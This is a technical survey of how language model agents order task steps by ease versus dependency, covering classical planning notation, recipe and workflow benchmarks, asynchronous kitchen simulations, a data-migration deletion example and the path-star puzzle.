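# Ordering tasks by ease rather than dependency in agent planning

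## What it means to order steps by dependency or by ease

Task ordering is the part of planning that decides which steps of a job come before others. It is an old problem in factories and operating systems, and it now arises for language model agents too. These are programs in which a language model, a system trained to predict text, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes them as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model reads the task, issues a command, reads the result and repeats until the job is done or a limit stops the loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, counted a system as an agent only if it could break a goal into subgoals and make "temporally dependent decisions". In practice,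 that meant at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

An agent can order its steps by dependency, doing each step only after the ones it relies on, or by ease, always choosing the remaining step that is simplest to write or quickest to finish. The two orders often coincide, which is much of why the question is hard to study. When they differ, an agent that orders by ease takes some steps before the ones they depend on, and if such a step is a deletion or a payment, it may be impossible to undo. No study appears to have scored agents' ordering against both ease and dependency, so the evidence is fragmentary, and each piece has other possible explanations.

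### Steps, preconditions and valid orders

A step is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out properly, and its effects are the facts it changes. Classical planning, a branch of AI that worked on such problems long before language models, has a compact notation for this. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, describe an action $a$ by three sets of facts: its preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, the facts it makes true, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. If the current state $s$ contains all the preconditions, the action turns it into

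$$\mathrm{Result}(s,a) = (s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a).$$

If a precondition is missing, Hoffmann and colleagues leave the result undefined, while *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2011) leaves the state unchanged. In a real file system, by contrast, a delete command runs without returning an error whether or not a copy of the file exists, so the definition of a precondition needs the word "properly".

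One step depends on another if it needs the other's result and so must come after it. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which uses cooking recipes, gives the usual test: a step must come earlier if its effects satisfy a precondition of the later step, or if the later step adds to or modifies what the earlier one produced. A dependency graph has a dot for each step and an arrow from each step to those that need its result. If a path of arrows leads from one step to another, even through other steps, their order matters. If no path connects them, they are independent and can come in either order. A valid order is any sequence in which every step comes after the steps it depends on. At least one exists as long as the arrows never form a loop.

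*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing. An agent has to create a private network, create a switch inside it, create a security group (a named set of firewall rules), authorise that group's rules, and start the machines. The network must come first, and the machines must come last because they need both the switch and the authorised group. The group must be created before its rules are authorised, but the switch can be created before, between or after those two steps. Only three of the 120 possible orders are therefore valid.

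A log of one successful run shows only one of the three orders, so a reader cannot tell which parts of that order were necessary. Li and colleagues infer the graph from many such logs. They treat a missing arrow as a worse mistake than a surplus one, because a missing arrow lets a step start too early and crash, while a surplus arrow makes the system wait when it could have worked in parallel. Where the true graph is unknown, they therefore keep an arrow once its probability reaches one third.

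### Three kinds of goal order, and a fourth that matters more

Planning researchers also speak of orders between goals, meaning the facts a plan has to bring about. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, sort them by what the order is for:

- Necessary: a robot has to unlock the outer door before it can get at the inner one.
- Reasonable: when the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, B goes onto C first, since otherwise A has to come off again.
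- Optimal: a ferry that is already at dock 1 boards the car waiting there before it sails to fetch another.

An agent that violates an optimal order makes an unnecessary trip, and one that violates a reasonable order has to undo and redo some work. An agent cannot violate a necessary order, in the strict sense of Hoffmann and colleagues, because every executable sequence obeys it. An agent that tries will fail, as when it cannot reach the inner door.

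The closest match for deleting a file too early is breaking what Koehler and Hoffmann call a forced order. Goal B has a forced order before goal A if, from every reachable state in which A has just come true and B is still false, no sequence of actions leads to B. An agent can break such an order, but it then reaches a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. The definition fits file deletion exactly if A is "the original is gone", B is "a good copy exists", and the original was the only source. If there is a working backup, the order is merely reasonable, because the agent can restore the file and try again.

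Koehler and Hoffmann found that most of the planning benchmarks available to them contained no forced orders. A score on such a benchmark can show that an agent orders steps badly, but not the consequences of bad ordering when it can't be undone. They also proved that deciding whether an order is forced, or even reasonable, is PSPACE-hard, which in their setting makes it as hard as the planning problem itself. Any planner, human or machine, can therefore be expected to take some kind of shortcut.

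### Ease of generation and ease of completion

A step can be "easy" in two senses. Ease of generation is the probability the model assigns to the step's text, given the text before it. Ease of completion is how little work the step is expected to take, measured in minutes, tool calls or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

Ease of generation has an exact form. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole plan is the product. For a prompt $p$ and a plan with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write it in the standard way:

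$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

A language model calculates a plan's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text so far. No factor represents a precondition or whether a backup exists. The model uses the same calculation whether the plan deletes first or last.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that any probability distribution over sequences can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, including that of a perfect planner that only writes valid plans. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not imply that language models cannot plan. Whether a model's next-token probabilities reflect preconditions depends on what it learned in training. Manuals and tutorials mostly put the backup before the deletion, so the probable order will often be valid too. The probable order is more likely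 to be invalid when a task looks like a familiar procedure but differs from it in one dependency.

There is evidence that a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the answer is, even on tasks where probability should not matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher, a task with one right answer. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was improbable. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found a weaker form of the same effect in OpenAI's o1, which also used fewer "thinking tokens" on the probable cases. The two senses of ease therefore coincided to some extent in o1. Both models are now old, and the studies measured accuracy, not the order of steps.

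This measure makes a short step look easier than a long one, even when the model assigns every token the same probability. Ten tokens at a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and forty give 0.015. Dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens removes this effect. Researchers should choose between the two versions before looking at the results, based on whether they want shorter steps to count as easier.

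Writing order can also conflict with dependency inside a single step. According to Anthropic's guide, some formats for file edits are much harder for a model to write than others. In a diff, a compact listing of changed lines, the model has to write a header giving the number of lines changing before it writes the new code, even though that number depends on the code.

A step that is easy to write may not be quick to carry out. "Back up the database" is a short, probable line that may start six hours of work, while a long, unusual configuration file is hard to write but takes effect in a second. A delete command is both easy to write and quick to run, so deletion deserves particular attention.

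### Where going by ease does no harm

Ease-first order means always taking the easiest remaining step next. It is a kind of greedy choice, which picks the step that scores best now without working out what it leads to. This is a good policy when the steps are independent. If three unrelated chores take 1, 5 and 30 minutes, doing the shortest first finishes them at minutes 1, 6 and 36, an average of 14.3, while doing the longest first finishes them at minutes 30, 35 and 36, an average of 33.7. Both orders take 36 minutes in total, but shortest first gives useful results sooner.

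The same holds within a dependency graph if the agent chooses only among steps whose prerequisites are all complete. Li and colleagues call this set the frontier. An agent that repeatedly completes the easiest step on the frontier and then updates the frontier will always produce a valid order. The order can be invalid if the agent instead chooses the easiest of all remaining steps, including those that are not ready.

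Hirsch and colleagues found a result consistent with this, though in a simple search program rather than a language model. The program favoured partial plans that had already met the most goals. On small ferry problems, where no goal blocks another, it solved 63%, while random moves solved 3%. On small block-stacking problems, it solved 25% and random moves solved 33%. With 30 test problems per domain, the block-stacking gap is two or three problems, so it is safer to conclude that the program did no better than chance there.

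Even on the frontier, the easiest step is not always the best one to take next. The statistical model of Li and colleagues prioritises the step that unlocks the most later work, because if a bottleneck is going to fail, it is better to learn this early. An agent that does the small tasks first may spend an hour on them before reaching the one hard step that shows the whole job is impossible.

### An example: moving data and deleting the original

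A job to move data might have five steps: back up the data, verify the backup, copy the data to a new location, check the copy, and delete the original. The backup has to exist before it can be verified, the copy has to exist before it can be checked, and deletion should come after the other four steps. Five stehave 120 possible orders, and 24 of them put deletion last. Half of those 24 put the backup before its verification, and half of those 12 also put the copy before its check, which leaves 6 valid orders. An agent can choose among these 6 by ease.

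Hypothetical failure rates can illustrate the harm that the other 114 can cause. In this example, a copy fails silently 2% of the time, a backup is unusable 5% of the time, and each check misses 5% of faults. These events are independent, and the agent repairs any fault it finds before it deletes anything.

| Completed before deletion | Calculation | Data lost per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy only | 0.02 | 20,000 |
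| Copy and its check | 0.02 × 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Copy and an unverified backup | 0.02 × 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Copy, its check and an unverified backup | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 50 |
| All four steps | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 2.5 |

Deleting the original straight after copying loses the data in 2% of runs, while a valid order loses it in about 2.5 runs per million, or 8,000 times less often. The agent may take the same five steps in both cases. A check that runs after the deletion can still detect a bad copy, but the original is no longer there to copy again.

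The bottom row's figure of 2.5 losses per million depends heavily on the failures being independent. A full disk or an expired password can spoil both the copy and the backup, and a faulty checking tool can miss both failures. If one run in 10,000 has such a shared fault, that adds about 100 losses per million, far more than the original 2.5. The valid order is then still safer than deleting after the copy alone, but only by a factor of about 200.

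The example also shows how bad ordering can go unnoticed. In 98% of runs, the hasty agent completes every step and ends up with a good copy. Studies of ordering therefore have to score the order itself, because a tester who checked only whether the data survived would need 35 runs for a better than even chance of seeing a single loss.

### What would count as evidence

If an agent deletes too early, ease is one possible reason, but the early deletion alone does little to support that explanation over others. Stronger evidence would come from a set of tasks in which ease and dependency favor opposite orders, with ease measured separately from the agent's choice.

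Many existing tasks fail the first requirement because easy steps tend to come early. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) trains a game-playing agent on goals sorted by difficulty, since an agent given a goal too soon may lack the sub-skills that make it manageable. Over three runs each, the agent mastered 18 skills in that order and an average of 16.7 in a random order. Difficulty is a proxy for dependency there, so a planner that followed either would behave much the same. A better test includes both tasks in which the prerequisite is the harder step and tasks in which it is the easier one. An agent that follows dependency will order the steps correctly in both, while one that follows ease will do so only when the prerequisite is easier. An even better test keeps the dependency fixed and changes only the ease, for instance by making the backup's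 verification a single command in one version and a long manual comparison in another. If the order flips, ease is the likely cause.

To measure ease of generation, a researcher can feed the model a fixed text and read off the probability of each token. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses this technique, called teacher forcing, to score answers to reasoning problems, and it would work equally well for candidate steps. But a low probability does not always mean difficulty. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that many low-probability tokens are interchangeable words such as "Okay" and "Alright", where the model had several equally good ways to go on, so it would help to score each step in several phrasings. It would also help to score each step at the point where the agent has to choose, because *RelayGen* (2026) found that generation difficulty, measured by token probabilities, varies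 a good deal within one long output.

The best way to measure how easy a step is would be to give the agent that step alone and record the time and number of tool calls it takes. Asking the model for an estimate takes less effort and is perhaps good enough for a ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its success on mathematical conjectures. Its forecasts were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. The model had picked the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least an even chance, so its forecasts for harder ones remain unknown. The forecasts also estimated the chance of success, which is not quite the same as the amount of work.

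Three rival explanations remain. The agent may not know the dependency. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists failure to identify dependencies between subtasks among the known weaknesses of agents. The agent may instead copy the order of the prompt. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, was told to describe six panels in a stated order and followed all 720 possible orders perfectly. When the prompt gave no order, the model in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) listed items from left to right. Finally, the agent may hold a false belief about the state of the world, such as that last night's backup succeeded, and its order would have been right if that belief had been true.

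| Explanation for acting too early | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| Ease-first order | The agent names the dependency correctly when asked, yet its order changes with the ease of the steps |
| Dependency unknown | The agent answers wrongly when asked which step needs which, and orders correctly once told |
| Copying the prompt | The order follows the list in the prompt when the researcher shuffles it |
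| False belief | The order fits the state the agent describes, and improves once it sees the true state |

Shuffling the prompt rearranges a task but may also make it harder to understand. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which performance fell by over 30% when premises came in an unnatural order. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a reordering raised Code Llama 13B from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference but made GPT-4 Turbo worse. Each ordering task should therefore appear in many arrangements, with the prerequisite listed first as often as last.

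False beliefs need a separate control, and Xiao and Yu (2026) describe a useful design for one in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave search agents wrong initial hypotheses and recorded each stage, which separated agents that never opened the contrary evidence from agents that opened it and still answered wrongly. The equivalent for a deletion task is to record whether the agent checked for a backup. If it checked, found no backup and deleted the data anyway, a false belief is a poor explanation. If it never checked, it may have falsely believed that a backup existed or it may have been avoiding work, since assuming a backup exists is easier than checking.

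## Recipes and workflows: can models tell which step needs which?

An agent that takes a step too early may not know that the step depends on another. Researchers can check this without having the agent act, by giving a model a list of steps and asking which must come before which. In the most direct test, models from 2024 claimed too many dependencies. An agent that skips ahead to easy steps should instead miss dependencies. The results fit better with a model that assumes steps must be done in the order they are written.

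### Questions about recipes

Lal and colleagues built that test, CaT-Bench, from recipes that annotators had already turned into dependency graphs. From 57 recipes they made 2,840 yes/no questions, such as whether step 8 must happen before step 10, or step 10 after step 8. The right answer is yes for half of the questions, where one step depends on the other, and no for the rest, where the steps are independent.

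The researchers scored nine models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most cases of a given kind and is usually right when it identifies one. Random guessing gets about 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest when the models gave only an answer, with 0.60, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest when they also explained their answers, with 0.73. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, came out just before the paper was published and reached 0.80.

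The averages hide a lopsided pattern. The table gives the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly.

| Model (2024 scores) | Dependent pairs, answer only | Independent pairs, answer only | Dependent pairs, with explanation | Independent pairs, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 19 | 86 | 57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81 | 39 | 79 | 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 | 37 | 93 | 54 |
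| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 46 | 97 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 69 | 71 | 45 |

GPT-4o's answer-only figures imply that it answered yes to about 87% of the questions, when the correct share was 50%. Seven of the nine models leaned toward yes. Lal and colleagues guess that the models treated the written order of a recipe as a clue that later steps depend on earlier ones.

The question design makes this guess plausible. Every question follows the recipe's order, so a model that assumed each step needs all the earlier ones would get 100% of the dependent pairs right and 0% of the independent ones. GPT-4o's scores of 92% and 19% are fairly close to that, so the 92% is weak evidence that it recognises dependencies. However, a model that tended to answer yes to any question would produce the same numbers.

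Lal and colleagues also swapped the two independent steps within the recipe and asked the same numbered question again. The right answer is still no, but GPT-4o gave the same answer both times in only 48% of cases, so the order of the steps affects its answers. A model that looked only at the step numbers would have said yes both times, but for agreement to be as low as 48%, GPT-4o's share of yes answers must have fallen from 81% to 67% or less after the swap. Perhaps it relied on both the order on the page and the order in which cooks usually do things.

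Ease explains these errors poorly. The models did not choose a step to carry out, and Lal and colleagues did not vary how much work the steps took. An agent drawn to an easy step would also have to overlook a dependency, whereas these models mostly invented dependencies. An agent that treats every earlier line as a prerequisite will follow the list in order, which is slow but safe if that order is valid. It is dangerous if a user writes "delete the old files and make sure there's a backup", because the agent would delete the files before checking for a backup.

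Some of the errors were the dangerous kind, where the model misses a real dependency. Lal and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave with explanations. In 40% of them, the model had missed a dependency that runs through an intermediate step, for instance that cooling a cake depends on mixing the flour, because baking comes in between. In another 38%, it failed to see what a step produces or requires. These 50 cases may not be typical of its errors, because in the table GPT-4o invented about three dependencies for every one it missed in that setting.

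The bias remained when models reasoned before answering. GPT-4o then answered yes for 98% of the dependent pairs, but its overall F1 was only 0.60, compared with 0.70 when it answered first and explained afterwards. Even o1-preview did somewhat better on dependent pairs than on independent ones, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76.

### Taking away the written order

*MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) is a newer recipe test that controls for both the written order of the steps and a model's tendency to answer yes. It uses dependency graphs that crowdworkers drew for 300 illustrated Italian recipes. The model answers three yes-or-no questions about each pair of steps: whether the first must come before the second, whether it must come after, and whether the two can run in parallel. It gets credit only if it answers yes to the right question and no to the other two. Each pair also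 appears in reverse, so a model that always favours the step it reads first will fail half of the dependent pairs.

The best accuracy was 0.69. Independent pairs make up 45% of the total, so a model that called every pair independent would score 0.45. The six models included GPT-5.1, which Roccabruna and colleagues could afford to run on only a fifth of the test recipes.

Another way to remove the clue is to shuffle the steps and ask for the right order. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, restored the original order for 63.0% of them, but for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Gemini 3 Flash restored the order for 59%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B for 16%. Ordering seems to be partly a separate skill, because Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.6-sol at spotting a step that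 did not belong, 71% to 67%.

These scores probably understate the models' ability. Rahmani and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the wikiHow order exactly, even when two independent steps could be swapped. Longer procedures have more such pairs, so some of the drop to 33.1% may come from the scoring. The reference orders are also imperfect, since in a sample of 200 procedures, a majority of human annotators judged the order correct for 81.5% of them.

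Rahmani and colleagues also had the models write plans from scratch. An automated judge, which accepts a different order if the plan still works, found no critical failure in 92.1% of GPT-5.6-sol's plans. The two tasks differ in more than the scoring, since a model that writes its own plan also picks its own steps. Still, the 29-point difference suggests that many of the "failures" behind the 37% rate are harmless. Across models, the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.96.

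A model can't put a shuffled list of steps in order by copying the prompt, so one that does well must know something about how the steps relate. It may know which steps depend on which, or it may just be familiar with how people usually describe the task. Rahmani and colleagues repeated their tests on 214 procedures published in 2026 and found stable scores, which makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the articles. But a new article about cleaning an oven will still resemble the old ones, so the models could still be relying on familiarity.

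### From a task to a graph

An agent usually has to work out the steps as well as their order. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests both with a benchmark called WorfBench. A model receives a task and a list of available actions. It writes the subtasks as a numbered chain, then adds arrows between the numbers to turn the chain into a graph. One task is to check whether two email addresses are disposable and look up the mail servers for each. The reference answer has four subtasks, with an arrow from each address's check to its lookup.

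That reference graph is doubtful, because a mail-server lookup does not need the result of the disposability check. GPT-4 drew the arrows in the reference graphs and five volunteers checked the test set, but some arrows may still reflect the wording of the task more than a real dependency.

To score an answer, Qiao and colleagues match the model's subtasks to the reference subtasks by meaning. If the model wrote $n$ subtasks and the reference has $m$, the scores are

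$$F_{\text{chain}} = \frac{2l}{n+m}, \qquad F_{\text{graph}} = \frac{2k}{n+m}.$$

Here $l$ is the length of the longest sequence of matched subtasks that agrees with some valid order of the reference graph, and $k$ is the size of the largest set of matched subtasks whose arrows are the same in both graphs. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) still uses both measures.

An error by o1-preview shows how the two scores can differ. The task was to scan a log file, fetch a network policy and collect publicity figures, none of which depends on the others. The model named all three subtasks correctly but drew arrows from the first to the other two. Its chain is a valid order, so $l = 3$ and the chain score is 1. Its graph matches the reference only for the second and third subtasks, which have no arrow between them in either graph, so $k = 2$ and the graph score, counting just the three subtasks, is about 0.67.

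The models, all from 2024 or earlier, each scored 14 to 20 percentage points lower on graphs than on chains. GPT-4 averaged 67.3% on chains and 52.5% on graphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.7% and 52.5%, and o1-preview 66.7% and 51.6%.

Much of the shortfall comes from models choosing the wrong subtasks. When Qiao and colleagues supplied the correct subtasks and asked only for the dependencies between them, GPT-4's graph score rose to 74.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 75.7%. The remaining shortfall of about 25 points is a better measure of how badly these models recognised dependencies than the full shortfall.

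The graph score doesn't measure how often models would act too early, though, because it treats missing and surplus arrows alike. o1-preview's surplus arrows would only make an agent wait. Separate counts of missing and surplus arrows would be more useful for studying premature steps.

### When the slow step should start first

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, points out that a graph can look plausible and still execute poorly. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025) tests execution by having models act in a simulated kitchen. Every action takes effect immediately in the synchronous tasks, but in the asynchronous tasks some actions take time, such as cooking a patty or filling a pot, and the agent can do other things meanwhile.

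Even when neither of two steps depends on the other, one order can be faster if the agent can do one step while waiting for the other to finish. An agent making a burger can cut the lettuce before or after it puts the patty on the stove. Suppose cutting takes three minutes, starting the patty takes one, and the patty then cooks for ten. The total is 14 minutes if the agent cuts the lettuce first, but 11 if it starts the patty first, because it cuts the lettuce while the patty cooks.

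Whether ease-first order gets this wrong depends on how ease is measured. If the easier step is the one that finishes sooner, the lettuce is easier (three minutes against eleven), so an ease-first agent would do it first and waste time. If the easier step is the one that takes less of the agent's own work, starting the patty is easier, and the ease-first order is also the fastest.

GPT-4o solved 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones in the 2025 results. It used ReAct, a common version of the agent loop in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. A run counted as a success only if it took at most 1.5 times the optimal number of steps.

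Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that asynchronous runs succeeded 16% of the time when the agent prioritised the slow subtasks and 6% when it did not. There were only 11 successes in 100 runs, roughly 8 of 50 against 3 of 50, so the difference could be due to chance. In 53% of the failed asynchronous runs, the main problem was that the agent broke the rule allowing only one item at a station, rather than that it prioritised badly. For example, it tried to use a cutting board with something already on it. A clear board is a precondition for cutting, so this mistake is closer to a dependency error than bad prioritising is. But the simulator only blocks the action, and the agent can clear the board and try again.

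Newer models do better, but they still score lower on asynchronous tasks than on synchronous ones. In *MemPlan* (October 2026), GPT-5.1 with ReAct reached 63.6% on synchronous tasks and 24.7% on asynchronous tasks. The MemPlan method, which rebuilds a formal description of the problem after every step, reached 71.2% and 41.3%. Small models still struggle, with Qwen3-8B scoring close to zero on the asynchronous tasks in *PACE* (2026).

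Some higher scores come from looser step limits. *ReCAP* (2025) allows four times the optimal number of steps. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) allows three times the optimal number, and under that limit Qwen3-235B solved 31% of the asynchronous tasks with ReAct and 72% with a graph-based method. Neither paper's scores are comparable with the original 11%, though the second paper's comparison of the two methods is fair.

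### Writing the graph before acting

If models lose track of dependencies while they plan, one remedy is to make them write the dependencies down first. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-over-Graph*, split the work in two. The model first reads a description of a task and extracts a graph, with a duration for each subtask. It then receives the graph as input and writes a plan in which independent subtasks run in parallel. A subtask $i$ that takes time $\tau_i$ starts when the last of its prerequisites $D_i$ has ended, so

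$$\mathrm{End}(i) = \max_{j \in D_i} \mathrm{End}(j) + \tau_i.$$

On 200 written tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 89.5% without the graph to 93.5% with it. The share of plans that were also the fastest possible rose much more, from 14.5% to 41.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 19% to 38%, and to 83% when a version trained on abstract graphs did the planning. These gains came even though only 15% of the extracted graphs matched the original exactly. The rest were 82% similar on average.

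However, an explicit graph does not guarantee a valid order. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models abstract graphs of 10 to 50 nodes and counted how often a plan used a subtask before its inputs were available. GPT-4o did so in 44.0% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 30.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.6%. Training reduced Llama's rate to 4.8%. These are the clearest premature steps in any of these tests, and the models made them even though they were given every dependency. Because the nodes were abstract, the errors are little evidence about the role of ease of completion. They do show that not knowing the dependencies is too simple an explanation, since a model can be given them and still fail to use them.

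Ordinary software can enforce the order instead. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), models alone planned over 94% of the smallest problems correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. When the models instead translated each problem into constraints for a conventional solver, accuracy stayed above 96% on every part of a harder set of tasks. When the plan had to change during execution, accuracy with the solver fell to 46.1%, compared with 23.9% for the models alone.

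*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) applies the same idea to agents that act, using a method called Task-Decoupled Planning. A model acting as Supervisor splits the task into subtasks and lists the prerequisites of each. The system releases only subtasks whose prerequisites are complete. For each one, a Planner writes a short plan and an Executor carries it out, and both receive only the results they need from earlier subtasks. After each batch, the system can revise the graph of subtasks and prerequisites.

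The table compares it with ReAct and with Plan-and-Act, which writes one overall plan and revises it along the way. The tests are TravelPlanner (planning trips under constraints), HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) and ScienceWorld (simulated experiments). Each cell shows the DeepSeek-V3.2 score, then the GPT-4o score.

| Test (January 2026) | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | Task-Decoupled Planning |
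|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, average of six measures (%) | 30 / 28 | 25 / 26 | 34 / 30 |
| TravelPlanner, trips meeting every constraint (%) | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 0 |
| HotpotQA, correct answers (%) | 72 / 73 | 57 / 48 | 73 / 69 |
| ScienceWorld, average reward | 58.3 / 50.6 | 45.4 / 49.7 | 56.2 / 53.2 |

The gains over ReAct are small and in two cases negative, and almost no trip met every constraint under any method. The clearer benefit is that Task-Decoupled Planning produced 70% to 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, because a problem in one subtask did not make the agent replan the others. The experiment does not separate the effect of the graph from the effect of showing the model less text, so the improvement is hard to attribute to better ordering.

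This kind of scheduling ensures a valid order only for the dependencies the Supervisor has written down. If the graph has no subtask for verifying a backup, the system will let the deletion run without that check. The Supervisor's instructions may encourage this omission, since they recommend "avoiding unnecessary intermediate verification or redundant steps". That advice is sensible for answering a question from Wikipedia, where a wrong search wastes only a few tokens. For a task that ends in a deletion, the model would have to recognise which verification is necessary, and none of these tests measures whether it can.

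## Training and generation order: a graph puzzle and Sudoku

A model can be given every dependency and still use a step's result before it exists, as happened in the Plan-over-Graph tests. Puzzles help explain this because researchers can train a small model on one and know exactly which parts of the answer depend on which. In the path-star puzzle, a model learns all the easy steps but not the one hard decision that comes before them. In Sudoku, a model does far better if it fills in the easiest cell first, and the results differ because steps are easy for different reasons in the two puzzles.

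### A puzzle with one hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to test whether a model can work out a later part of an answer before it writes an earlier one. Several paths of equal length leave a central node and never branch or meet. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small instance in which the start is 4 and the goal is 7:

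```
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 8 → 2  → 7   (goal)
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model receives only nine shuffled pairs, such as "9 1", "10 6" and "8 2", not this layout. A person can solve the puzzle by working back from the goal, 7. Only 2 leads to 7, and only 8 leads to 2, so the first move, to 8, depends on nodes that come later in the answer.

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer from the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Here, this produces three prediction tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

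| Correct path so far | Node to predict | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the pair that begins with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the pair that begins with 2 |

Looking up a single pair is simple, and the model soon does it almost perfectly. It then has nothing more to learn from the later nodes, and only the 8 is left to learn. Predicting the 8 takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the prediction wrong, so the model gets no reward for partial progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that the search for the right combination grows exponentially with the number of lookups. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 lookups, there are 100,000 combinations.

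The model therefore guesses among the neighbours of the start. With $d$ paths, the probability it assigns to the correct one is roughly

$$\frac{1}{d} \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 = \frac{1}{d}.$$

Accuracy in the experiments was close to this figure, even after training on 200,000 examples and testing on graphs of the same shape. The result held for a small Transformer (the usual design for language models), the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

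After a bad start, a step can be easy to generate and still be wrong. In the three-path example, a model that guesses the first step will take a wrong path two times in three, and it will still give each later step on that path a probability close to 1. The models had to write from left to right, though, so they were not choosing the easiest steps first.

### Remedies, and a dispute about the cause

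The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer, so that the model writes the path from goal to start. When Bachmann and Nagarajan did this, each node needed only one lookup, and even small models learned the task. They also tried replacing the correct path so far with meaningless filler, so that the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. By Frydenlund's count, this worked in 5 of 15 experiments. In one of the graphs where it helped, the model learned the nodes near the goal first.

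Other training methods have since done better. On graphs with five paths of length five, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that learning to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy, while predicting several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph size tested, using a model trained to predict its own next internal state.

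Frydenlund reproduced the original failure. With two to five paths, all 11 training runs per setting failed, while every run with reversed answers succeeded. But training on only the first node, the hard one, also failed. This suggests that the easy nodes don't directly block the model from learning it, but don't help either.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), a later paper, showed that ordinary next-token training can work after small changes to the task. Hiding part of the correct path helps, as does mixing path lengths or choosing goals partway along a path. Frydenlund argues that these changes let the model learn shorter versions of the trace before the full one. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew.

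Frydenlund also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one test, the model first had to list the two ends of every path in sorted order. It could name the first end correctly but still fail to match it with the other end, even though matching them requires no choice between paths. The model solved the task in only 4 of 80 such runs.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to the next-token objective, since the failure persists with plenty of data. The two accounts are compatible if adding different kinds of examples helps but adding more of the same kind doesn't. Nagarajan seems to accept this in an online *FAQ*, saying that he expects a mixture of graph sizes to solve the problem.

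### Filling the easiest cell first

A model that could choose its writing order might avoid the trap by writing the goal first and then working backward. Frydenlund trained models that can fill positions in any order, but they did not find the backward order. On Sudoku, however, choosing the order by ease works well.

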